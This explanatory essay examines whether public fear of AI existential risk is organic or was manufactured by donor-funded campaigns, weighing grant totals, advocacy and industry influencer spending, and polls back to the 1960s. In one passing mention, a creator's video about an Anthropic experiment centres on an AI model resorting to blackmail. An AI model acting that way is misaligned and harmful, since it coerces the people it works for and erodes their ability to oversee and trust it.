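# Is public alarm about AI risk organic or manufactured by funded campaigns?

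## What exactly is the charge, and what would show it to be true?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is research and advocacy that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Part of the field deals with existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A small number of wealthy donors pay for much of that work, and many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement for using evidence to do the most good. Critics most often name Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

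Warnings about extinction reached a wide audience in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Since then, critics have charged that the public's fear of AI was produced by donors' spending. Concern is organic if people would hold it without any organised, paid effort to persuade them, and manufactured if it would be absent, or much smaller, without that effort. Nobody can measure how worried the public would have been without the donors' spending, so all the evidence on the question is indirect.

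### How the charge grew

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, did most of the research behind the charge. At first she blamed several parties. In *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, published on the blog Techdirt in spring 2023, she accused effective altruist institutes of living off "Panic-as-a-Business" and newspapers of scaremongering. She also read the gloomy remarks of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as advertising for a powerful product.

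By December of that year, the charge centred on money. Weiss-Blatt's year-end essay, *2023*, also on Techdirt, used public grant records to argue that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into an "AI Existential Risk" ecosystem since 2014. She called the result a well-oiled machine. She still put some of the blame on the press. In her account, the turning point came in February 2023, when a New York Times columnist published an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot and other outlets began trying to outdo one another. She names no donor behind that column. Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy* summarised a separate two-part series in which she accused safety groups of testing messages on the public to bring a fringe idea into the mainstream.

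She also drew a map of the ecosystem, showing hundreds of entities, which reached a much larger audience through All-In, a podcast hosted by four technology investors. One of the four, David Sacks, was by then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In the episode of 31 May 2025, *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*, co-host Jason Calacanis asked for the map to be shown on screen, put the funding at $1.6 billion and used the word "astroturfing". Sacks described the groups as fronts for one ideology whose aim was global regulation of AI.

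In November 2025 Sacks gave the idea its best-known name, the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He wrote on X that this complex, backed by $1 billion, had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI, and he cited much more positive poll numbers from China as evidence, according to Roytburg's Fortune report, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). President Trump took up the theme ten months later, in posts on 14 September that ABC News covered in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, wrote that Trump was combining his own grievances with a story about manufactured panic that Sacks and other Silicon Valley allies already told.

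### The case at its strongest, and the replies

The accusers begin by arguing that the money comes from a few people. Weiss-Blatt claims that more than $1 billion for existential risk work came from a small group: Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the exchange FTX. She says Open Philanthropy gave by far the most. Her total includes money for research on the risk as well as for efforts to persuade people about it.

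The accusers also point to repetition. On the podcast, Sacks read from Weiss-Blatt's article, listing near-identical names and logos, the same talking points, the same people under new titles and the same source of funds. On this view, a newspaper reader who sees warnings from ten institutes has heard from only one or two. As an example of payment for coordination, Weiss-Blatt (2026) reports in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000 for policy work and "messaging cohesion" among people who work on existential risk.

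In Weiss-Blatt's account, the result was a wave of coverage set off by two open letters in 2023. She says each of the groups behind the letters got about nine tenths of its money from one source: Elon Musk for the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy for the Center for AI Safety. Opinion pages filled with doomsday pieces, and legislators invited the writers to testify. Leading figures in the movement claimed victory, including Robert Wiblin of the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who said extinction fears had "largely won the public debate". Roytburg quotes her conclusion that this is "not a grassroots movement" and that it runs from the top down.

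The accusers also see a motive. Sacks noted that Holden Karnofsky, who set up Moskovitz's grantmaking, is married to a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Another co-host, Chamath Palihapitiya, said that Anthropic's warnings tend to coincide with its fundraising. Palihapitiya's complaint is about a company's marketing and could be correct even if the donors influenced no one, so it is better kept separate from the charge against them.

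The argument gives good reason to think that a few people finance most organised warnings about extinction. It is weaker when it moves from funding to what the public believes, because a list of grants and institutes contains no information about anyone's opinions. Sacks tries to fill this gap with his comparison with China.

In reply, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Fortune that the organisation believes in technological progress, that AI brings large benefits along with unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum agree about the risks. This is relevant as a defence of the organisation's motives, but it doesn't address whether the grants changed public opinion.

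Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a prominent blog on effective altruism, made a more relevant objection. He told Roytburg that the ecosystem is "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics say, because the groups on the map, from university laboratories to blogs, use the same vocabulary but don't necessarily have a common plan. He also argued that the public's fears don't fit the theory: people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the billionaires talk about extinction. This objection is strong because the accusers' own evidence supports it. Weiss-Blatt stressed in 2023 that the half billion dollars did not cover work on the labour market, privacy, fairness or disinformation. If so, these grants did not make call centre workers fear for their jobs, at least not directly.

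### Three claims under one name

"The alarm is manufactured" can mean at least three things.

- *Creation.* Campaigns gave people a fear they would otherwise not have had.
- *Enlargement.* People were uneasy already, and campaigns made the unease stronger or more common.
- *Politicisation.* People were uneasy already and stayed about as uneasy as before, but campaigns turned the unease into a political issue.

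Understanding the politicisation claim requires two terms from the study of public opinion. Salience is how much people think about an issue without being prompted. Someone may tell a pollster that AI worries them but rarely think about it otherwise. Agenda-setting is influence over which subjects the news and the public pay attention to, rather than what they conclude about them, so a campaign can succeed at it without changing anyone's mind about whether AI is dangerous.

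The accusers move between these claims, sometimes within a few months. In a November post, according to Roytburg, Sacks made the creation claim, that the distrust is not organic at all. In May, on the podcast, he had said that loss of control and widespread job loss were "legitimate things to worry about" but that somebody was hyping them beyond the evidence. That is the enlargement claim, which is much easier to defend. Weiss-Blatt ends her December 2023 essay by saying that the movement had taken over the AI industry, media coverage and regulation. She does not list public opinion, and her claim is mostly about agenda-setting. In a more recent item in Reletter's *AI PANIC* listing, she says that years of extinction narratives "failed to resonate with the public". If she is right, the creation claim is hard to defend for fear of extinction, which is the fear the donors spent their money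 on.

Some campaigners agree with her. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concede that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. They are part of the effort to mobilise the public, and two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers concerned with AI safety.

The kind of fear matters as much as the amount. Polls pick up at least four kinds: general unease about where AI is going; worry about jobs; worry about children, privacy and personal relationships; and fear of extinction or loss of control. Donors could have created the last without affecting the others, and a poll question that asks only whether someone is "concerned about AI" lumps all four together. Trippenbach and colleagues also advise campaigners to talk about concrete harms instead of catastrophe. To the extent that groups follow this advice,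 worry about jobs is no longer a clear sign of organic concern, and evidence from before late 2025 is more useful than later evidence.

### Money, truth and disguise

None of the three claims bears on whether AI is dangerous. Public health agencies spent heavily to make people afraid of cigarettes, so much of that fear was manufactured in the sense defined above, but it was correct. Organic fears can also be baseless, as some food scares have been. In a 2023 essay defending AI, published by his venture capital firm a16z, Marc Andreessen divided AI's critics into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who stand to profit from regulation. But he said that impugning their motives was not enough and that their arguments had to be considered on the merits.

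Funding affects how much weight testimony deserves. If a donor hires only people who already think extinction is likely, the number of institute directors who hold that view is poor evidence for it. But the donor's selection does not refute the directors' arguments.

Astroturfing means passing off a paid or centrally run campaign as the spontaneous action of ordinary people. An institute that names its director, publishes a list of its donors and buys advertisements under its own name is not astroturfing, even if the advertisements are misleading. A top-down movement that admits to being one is not astroturfing either. Weiss-Blatt's map shows concentrated funding, which alone is not enough to prove astroturfing.

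Some accusations are specific enough to test. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, alleges that effective altruists set up the group Humans First and disguised it as a populist revolt from the right. Incorporation papers and donor records could confirm or refute that. Accusers do not always find such backing. In December 2025, Weiss-Blatt described Stop AI, a San Francisco Bay Area protest group whose slogans are as apocalyptic as any, as a loose grassroots body of volunteers without the billionaire funding common elsewhere in the ecosystem. The AI researcher Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, thought that an engineer who had resigned from Anthropic in alarm was sincere, but that an organised network had orchestrated the publicity.

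The accusation also applies to both sides. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, acknowledges that many well-funded groups are promoting warnings about AI, but argues that people close to the AI industry are promoting the claim of manufactured panic in the same way. If paid promotion were enough to discredit an opinion, it would discredit both views.

### What each claim predicts

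The three claims are testable because they have different implications. The relevant money is public-facing spending, which funds efforts to reach ordinary people through advertising, sponsored videos and the like, rather than research or work with officials. This distinction affects the dates because, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), donors spent a decade trying to persuade elite institutions before safety groups turned to recruiting video creators.

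| | Creation | Enlargement | Politicisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Little worry before public-facing spending, a jump after it | Worry exists beforehand and climbs faster once spending starts | Worry holds roughly steady; news coverage, bills and unprompted mentions of AI climb |
| Geography | Worry is high where campaigns ran and low elsewhere | Worry is common everywhere but grew more where campaigns ran | Worry is common everywhere; its place in politics varies with campaigning |
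| Subject | People fear extinction first, as the campaigns did | Fear of extinction grows faster than fear for jobs or privacy | People's own ranking barely changes; politicians take up the campaigners' subjects |
| Poll sponsorship | Only polls that advocates pay for find much worry | Independent polls find the worry and also the rise | Independent polls find the worry; advocates use their own polls to press politicians |
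| Size of effect | Messages shift opinion by tens of points, and the shift lasts | Messages shift opinion by a few points across a large audience | Messages need not shift opinion at all, only attention |

If a prediction in the creation column fails, the other two claims could still be true. For example, if pollsters with no stake in the issue found widespread worry years before anyone bought an advertisement, that would rule out creation as an explanation for general unease, but campaigns might still have added to it.

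Timing is the hardest of these tests to interpret because the campaigns and the technology arrived together. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, asking for a six-month halt to training the most powerful AI systems. A rise in worry between a poll in 2022 and one in late 2023 is equally consistent with donors' influence and with millions of people having tried ChatGPT. Older polls, and later periods in which spending rose sharply, are more informative.

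The alarm can also be explained without donors, and two critics who think it is mistaken trace it to causes much older than any grant. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is as scornful of AI doom as Sacks is. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he attributes the alarm to a popular culture shaped by nuclear weapons, a loss of faith in institutions after repeated public failures, and competition for attention in which frightening stories beat happy ones. Andreessen traced the fear of our own inventions back through *Frankenstein* to Prometheus.

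Suppose a video campaign reaches a fifth of a country's adults, one in ten of those viewers goes from unworried to worried, and half of those are still worried a year later. National worry then rises by one percentage point (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01). That would be a respectable return for an advertiser and would give some support to the enlargement claim, but the effect would have to be about fifty times larger to produce a worried majority from nothing. This rough estimate leaves out news coverage, which could give a small budget a much larger effect. An open letter costs very little, and if newspapers and broadcasters take it up, it reaches an audience that no safety group could have afforded to buy.

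## How much has been spent on reaching the public, and when?

According to Roytburg, Sacks said in November 2025 that Open Philanthropy's money had bought a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. The $1 billion he cited is a fair total for the whole field of AI safety. As far as the published figures show, only a small part of it went to publicity, mostly in 2025 and 2026.

### What the billion dollars paid for

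In an X post that the link collection *Test Information Space* reproduces, Weiss-Blatt added $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) to each of two tallies of grants, one of $500 million and one of $883 million. That gave her totals of about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, and she settled on "over $1 billion".

The $665 million is essentially one gift from Buterin in 2021. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page, the gift came without conditions, and part of it serves as an endowment to support the organisation for years. The institute's audited spending in 2025 was $46.2 million. So more than half of Weiss-Blatt's lower total is money that one organisation is spending gradually.

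The gift also casts doubt on Weiss-Blatt's claim in Techdirt that nearly 90% of FLI's money came from Musk. FLI credits Musk with seed money for an academic grant programme soon after its founding in 2014, but calls Buterin its largest donor "by far". Weiss-Blatt's figure might be right for a single year's income, but if the $665 million figure is correct, hers can't be right for FLI's whole history. Open Philanthropy was a minor donor to FLI, giving $1.9 million up to 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry. According to Weiss-Blatt, it was the main donor to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the other 2023 letter, the extinction statement.

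The $500 million tally consists mostly of research money. It probably derives from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a survey of grant databases on the internet forum LessWrong, because Weiss-Blatt describes what her sum leaves out in almost exactly the survey's words. The survey's totals for the four funders she names come to about $430 million:

- $336 million from Open Philanthropy since 2017
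- $53 million from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019
- about $32 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund in 2022
- about $10 million from the Long-Term Future Fund

Some dollars are counted twice because the bigger funds also give to the smaller ones. Typical recipients were technical groups such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, and people who wanted to retrain as safety researchers.

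Some of the donors' money went to people close to government. *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (Naked Capitalism, 2023) quotes Politico's finding that Open Philanthropy had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI and biosecurity researchers at RAND, Georgetown University's CSET and other Washington think tanks. Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Such spending could make AI risk a political issue without reaching any voters, so it is some evidence that funding politicised AI risk but very little evidence that funding created public alarm.

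This pattern goes back to the field's beginnings. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace it to two institutes that treated AI risk as a hard technical problem, and to the small circle of private donors who funded them. They contrast this "elite-led project" with the climate and animal welfare movements, which presented their causes as social problems early on. So the movement was led from the top down, but for most of its history it was aimed at other elites.

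The totals have since grown a great deal. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and more than $1 billion expected for 2026. These figures cover technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people for the field), so grants for policy or communication may come on top. The four AI grants that the post names are worth about $308 million together:

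- $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation
- more than $70 million for Redwood Research
- $68 million for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress
- $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety

None of these is a publicity grant, although journalists and campaigners can of course use Epoch's data.

The LessWrong survey puts Open Philanthropy's 2024 giving at only $63.6 million, well under half of the grantmaker's own figure. The survey relies on published grants and a narrower definition of AI safety. Anyone who adds up public databases, as Weiss-Blatt did, is likely to undercount. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, has estimates for each funder that total roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, again with some double counting. The 2026 total includes $250 million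 from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI and is therefore unlikely to be part of a conspiracy against AI. The accusers' $1 billion is now less than one year's giving, but they are wrong about what the money was for.

### The turn to the public

Groups that addressed ordinary voters began to appear in 2023. PauseAI organised protests, the AI Policy Institute commissioned polls, and ControlAI campaigned in Britain. Before 2025, the largest identifiable payments for reaching a general audience went to video makers. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*, a machine-compiled copy of grant records, lists three Open Philanthropy grants totalling $7.3 million to Kurzgesagt, a German channel of animated science films. Two of the grants date from March 2022 and May 2023, and none is labelled as AI funding. Rational Animations, a smaller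 channel that does cover AI risk, had spent over $4 million by 2025.

The two channels add up to about $11 million, or 1% of Weiss-Blatt's lower total, even if every Kurzgesagt film is counted as though it were about AI. The true figure for those years must be somewhat higher, because FLI and the Center for AI Safety also did their own publicity work. It would have to be many times higher for Sacks's term, "propaganda money", to be a fair description of the whole.

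The change came in 2025 and is clearest in FLI's accounts. FLI spent $5.8 million on media and outreach that year, an eighth of its budget. Its total spending on reaching the public may have been higher, because it also paid $6.5 million in contract and professional fees and gave $26.7 million to other charities, some of which work on messaging. Nobody outside FLI can say how much of this combined $39 million went to persuading the public, but $5.8 million is a reasonable minimum.

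ControlAI paid to reach other people's audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that the group's own YouTube videos had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026 combined. A single paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, and an episode of Hank Green's science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. The newspaper did not report what ControlAI paid for either. Green accepted the sponsorship but said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

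In the same year, FLI opened its Digital Media Accelerator, which gives grants to people who make online content. The Inquirer found a planned budget of $100,000 a month ($1.2 million a year) in FLI's application form and counted 30 funded projects by April 2026. As of September 2026, FLI's *Digital Media Accelerator* page listed the industry's "race-to-replace", harms and incidents, and losing control of advanced systems as priority topics.

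The Frame Fellowship trained new presenters during an eight-week residence in San Francisco from January to March 2026, according to its founder's account, *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. The organisers chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants, and the fellows produced over 260 pieces with an estimated 7 million views. Afterwards, 60% of them got funding or contracts from groups including FLI and ControlAI. According to the Inquirer, fellows had to devote 60% of their output during the programme to AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. A second cohort was due to run from August to November. The founder's account does not give a budget.

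Campaigners thought this kind of attention was cheap. Manifund's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* set out to measure channels by quality-adjusted minutes watched per dollar, and Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* promised about 120 viewer minutes per dollar. At that rate, $1 million would buy 120 million minutes, or less than half a minute for each of the roughly 260 million American adults. Money is also a poor guide to reach. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, told the Frame fellows about a video on an Anthropic experiment that flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". It then got 10 million views, several times as many as either of ControlAI's sponsored videos.

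The biggest single item is Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign that FLI launched on 9 February 2026 in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) reported that it "could spend up to $8 million", with an initial six- to seven-figure sum in each state. The $8 million is a ceiling for the whole campaign, but later accounts have treated it as money already spent. The summary of *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI?", 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, says that FLI put $8 million into recruiting ordinary people to spread its story. The article's more specific figure, $1.2 million for advertising in North Carolina, does fit FLI's announcement.

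From February 2026 onwards, donors funded advertisements about work and family in five states. The advertisements praise the hands that built America, and the announcement quotes Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after using a chatbot. Neither mentions extinction.

In May 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) added a smaller grant of $250,000 for its *AI Narrative Project* (2026), which engages storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media. If FLI spends everything it has announced, these 2026 programmes would total about $9.5 million, under 1% of what Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit that year.

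The reasons campaigners give for turning to the public weigh against the charge that they had already manufactured its alarm. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, told the Inquirer that there was a "massive awareness gap with the public". In June 2026, according to Huxiu, the Center for AI Safety was advertising for a social media manager, saying that public awareness was still the largest bottleneck in AI safety. They may have exaggerated the gap, since an unsolved problem helps with fundraising and recruiting. But they would have had less reason to start again with YouTube if they believed that a decade of spending had already frightened the public.

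### Who disclosed the money

FLI requires creators in its accelerator to disclose its support. It also announced Protect What's Human under its own name, and Green has publicly discussed his deal with ControlAI. These arrangements are not astroturfing, though viewers may dislike them. The Frame Fellowship also publicised itself, but someone who sees a fellow's clip on TikTok may never learn that the fellowship exists.

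The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism reaches the public through newsrooms. Its fellowship places reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME and the Guardian and pays their salaries, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Tarbell's money comes from Open Philanthropy, FLI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund. Tarbell also makes grants for single articles. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile account, puts the average grant at more than $7,600, a figure it attributes to Tarbell's public accounting, and the maximum at $20,000.

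The Dossier concedes that every funded story carries a line naming Tarbell, and that Tarbell says its donors and staff have no input into the text. Its better argument is that Tarbell can influence which stories exist without editing them, because a panel scores the applications and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree. This is a fair point about agenda-setting, but showing that the grants made reporting on AI more frightening would require a comparison of funded and unfunded coverage, which The Dossier doesn't offer.

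One of two more doubtful cases on the safety side is Protect What's Human. Huxiu describes a recruitment page for it, run by a public relations firm called People First, that seeks construction workers, teachers, parents and veterans to make posts. According to Huxiu, recruits follow a common framework, can have any number of followers, and are paid in 10 to 15 working days. In its announcement, FLI promises to "spotlight" the stories of everyday Americans but doesn't mention paying for them. The posts are ordinary testimonial advertising if they are labelled as paid, and outright astroturfing if they aren't. Huxiu's description mentions no labelling rule.

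The physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder described the other case in a video on 5 September 2026. According to Huxiu, an agency offered her a high fee to warn that AI would destroy humanity. The script was already written, including the papers she should cite and the fear she should show, and the agency would not name its client. She refused. If she had accepted without disclosing the fee, her viewers would have mistaken a paid script for a scientist's own opinion. But without the client's name, nobody can attribute the offer to FLI, Coefficient Giving or anyone else, and it adds nothing to the spending total. Hossenfelder also said that other buyers pay creators for optimism about AI.

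### Money spent to make people favour AI

The largest known fund on the industry's side is Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that may raise unlimited money to influence elections). Huxiu reports that the group claimed more than $140 million in donations and pledges and had $51 million in cash in April 2026. Its backers include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the venture capital firm a16z. OpenAI said it had no organisational tie to the group and had given it no company money. Sacks had by then started his own AI super PAC, according to the Inquirer.

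Comparing the $140 million with FLI's $8 million does not settle the argument, and treating it as if it did would repeat the accusers' error with the $1 billion. A super PAC exists to help candidates win, its advertisements need not mention AI, and pledged money may not have been spent.

Build American AI, a non-profit that doesn't disclose its donors, is a closer match for the safety groups' creator programmes. It has ties to Brockman and to a16z's founders. According to Huxiu, WIRED found that it was offering TikTok creators with mid-sized followings $5,000 a video to tell viewers that safety regulation would make America lose the technology race. Huxiu estimates this is close to a month's normal income for such a creator.

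The best-documented case of concealment involves Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published on 16 November 2026, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money over more than a year to promote largely pro-industry articles. Philip Dowdell, the reporter, found them by following their shortened links, which passed through a tracking address, mycreator.studio, before reaching the article. Many of the final web addresses named "urban_legend" as the source of the click. An old copy of the firm's terms shows it pays creators for each click, sign-up or similar action.

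Dowdell counted at least two dozen AI campaigns. Some defended the sale of Nvidia's chips to China, and others attacked "AI doomers" or called Anthropic and OpenAI "woke". Most posts had no advertising label, but one had a label that mentioned Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, senior policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, which has links to Sacks and is another group with undisclosed donors. Schachtel also publishes The Dossier, the newsletter that attacked Tarbell's grants. Several of the promoted articles looked bought as well. For example, the site Lyceum launched in June 2026, and every policy editorial it ran without a byline in its first two months was tied to an Urban Legend campaign.

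This fits the definition of astroturfing better than anything on the safety side with comparable evidence. But Dowdell inferred the payments from links and had no invoices, Urban Legend declined to comment, and Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies. The links also don't identify the client behind most campaigns. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety line, so somebody worried about AI may have used the same service.

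The table leaves out the companies' ordinary product advertising, which is also meant to make people like AI. Its second column covers all giving for AI safety, nearly all of it for purposes other than publicity.

| Year | All AI safety giving | Spent or planned to warn the public | Spent or planned to make people favour AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2020 | Musk's seed money for FLI's research grants; $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy to FLI (2015); larger research grants from 2017 | No large programme identified | No large programme identified |
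| 2021 | Buterin's gift to FLI, which Weiss-Blatt puts at $665 million | No large programme identified | No large programme identified |
| 2022 | About $32 million from the FTX Future Fund, besides other funders | $3 million to Kurzgesagt, not labelled as AI | No large programme identified |
| 2023 | About $46 million from Open Philanthropy and $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.7 million to Kurzgesagt, not labelled as AI; first groups aimed at voters | No large programme identified |
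| 2024 | $111 million by the LessWrong survey; $168 million from Open Philanthropy alone by its own count | Rational Animations, over $4 million across all years to 2025 | No large programme identified |
| 2025 | About $550 million | FLI media and outreach, $5.8 million; ControlAI's sponsored videos, price unknown | Leading the Future starts raising money; Urban Legend campaigns, price unknown |
| 2026 | About $1.8 billion expected | Protect What's Human, up to $8 million; FLI accelerator, $1.2 million a year if on plan; AI Narrative Project, $250,000; Frame Fellowship, cost unknown | Leading the Future, over $140 million raised or pledged in total, mainly for elections; Build American AI, $5,000 a video; Urban Legend campaigns continue to November |

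## What did polls find before the campaigns began?

Donors spent almost all of their known money aimed at the public after 2022, so polls up to January 2023 are the closest thing to a record of what people thought without that spending. These polls also predate the Bing chatbot column that Weiss-Blatt sees as the turning point for the press.

The polling record has large gaps. The most useful polls repeat questions in the same words over years so that pollsters can compare the answers. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) describes such data on AI as rare, and one of the few regular series, YouGov's on workers' fear of automation, only begins in January 2021. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of 218 studies from 2014 to 2023 and still listed the lack of good tracking surveys as a critical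 gap.

### Computers and robots before 2014

Unease about thinking machines is much older than AI safety philanthropy. *Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies* (Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson, 1987) cites a 1963 survey in which people regarded the computer as awesome but useful. In 1971 AFIPS, a federation of computing societies with no reason to make people afraid of its members' machines, ran a national survey with Time magazine. In that survey, 54% agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number, and 40% disagreed (*Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society*, Creative Computing, 1976). A larger share expected computers to improve life (Reese et al., 1987). In a 1971 Canadian government survey, 28% thought computers would take over personal lives (*The Public Looks at Computer Services*, Social Survey Research Centre,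 1972).

This unease could also fade. When Creative Computing, a magazine for computer enthusiasts, put the same statement to adults four years later, only 37% agreed, though its respondents may have liked computers more than most people did. Fear for jobs was also low in 1965, when 8% of respondents to a Harris poll cited in Marist Poll's *Time Machine* felt threatened by automation at work and more than three quarters thought it would make no difference.

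In 1987 the research firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans what effect computers with AI would have on society. 39% expected more harm than good, 20% expected more good than harm, and 29% expected about equal amounts of each. These figures come from the Monmouth University Polling Institute, which asked the question again in 2015 and does not say who paid for the 1987 poll.

Europeans were more positive, at least about robots. In February and March 2012, interviewers visited 26,751 people in the 27 member states of the European Union for a directorate of the European Commission, according to *Public Attitudes Towards Robots (2012)* (2017). Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining* reports that 76% thought robots were good for society, but 70% thought they steal people's jobs and 91% thought they need careful management. In the next survey,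 two years later, the figures were 72%, 70% and 89%. Most people who thought robots were good for society must also have thought they steal jobs, since the percentages for those two views add up to far more than 100%.

### What the newspapers printed

Frightening news coverage could have alarmed the public without any funded campaign. Fast and Horvitz (2016) tested something close to this in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They took every New York Times article from January 1986 to the middle of 2016, more than three million, and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated its outlook from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked any specific hopes and fears.

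Coverage of AI rose steeply from late 2009, and hopeful articles outnumbered gloomy ones by roughly two or three to one over the thirty years. But the share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. By 2010–2015, "doomsday" was among the subject keywords most closely associated with AI.

The figures on loss of control are based on only 231 mentions in thirty years, and a mention counted if even one worker labeled it that way. When Fast and Horvitz checked that rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. But they found a similar rise in Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015, so the trend was probably not limited to one newspaper.

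The start of the boom does not fit well with the claim that funded campaigns manufactured public alarm. The boom followed a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar in California, where AI researchers debated whether to limit research that could lead to loss of human control. The field's professional association had set up the panel, and Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was one of its two chairs, so he was partly measuring the effects of his own work. The warning was top-down, but it came from computer scientists and reached the front page without paid advertising.

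### The first polls on human survival

From 30 March to 2 April 2015, the Monmouth University Polling Institute polled 1,005 American adults by telephone at its own expense. It asked how worried they were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Forty-four percent were worried (16% very and 28% somewhat), while 55% were not too worried or not at all worried. On the old Cambridge Reports question, 42% now expected more harm than good and 11% expected more good than harm. Seventy-two percent thought that thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy.

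YouGov's polling for the British Science Association had a similar result. One in three people saw the rise of AI as a threat to humanity, according to a 2015 headline that Fast and Horvitz cite.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that campaigns created the alarm, since the public-facing programmes did not yet exist. But several prominent warnings about AI preceded the 2015 poll. *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about how advanced AI could end in catastrophe, came out in 2014. Musk called AI the biggest existential threat that autumn, and the physicist Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning. The Future of Life Institute published its first open letter in January 2015, less than three months before Monmouth began its poll. There seems to be no comparable American poll on extinction from before 2014, so nobody can measure how much these warnings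 contributed to the 44%.

Monmouth's breakdown suggests that the effect was small. Among people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, 44% were worried about the human race, compared with 47% of those who had heard nothing at all. College graduates were surely more likely to have read Bostrom, but only 28% of them were worried, compared with 54% of people who had not gone beyond high school. The share of people expecting more harm than good had risen by only three points since 1987, although the share expecting more good than harm had nearly halved.

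This evidence is not decisive. Someone could pick up Musk's opinion from a headline and still tell an interviewer that they had heard nothing about recent developments. People who follow technology also tend to like it, which could hide an effect of the warnings on them. Even if the warnings raised the 44%, they would only partly support the charge that funded campaigns manufactured the alarm. A handful of prominent people, some with ties to the later donors, brought the subject to public attention, but newspapers reported their views without being paid to.

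Fiction reached many more people than Bostrom did. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) told Fortune readers that the idea of devices destroying their makers had always haunted the human race, citing Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science-fiction magazines. Penn State's account of the "mechanical brains" of the 1950s cites *Desk Set*, a 1957 film in which a computer fires a television network's entire research department and then the head of the network.

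It is difficult to measure how much such stories contributed. *Scary Robots*, a survey of public responses to AI, asked people about four hopes and four matching fears that recur in English-language stories about intelligent machines, but agreement with one of these fears doesn't reveal where a person got it. Film studios spent money on frightening people to sell tickets, not to change their views on AI policy, so this report counts a fear learned from films as organic. Such a fear can still be a poor guide to the actual risk.

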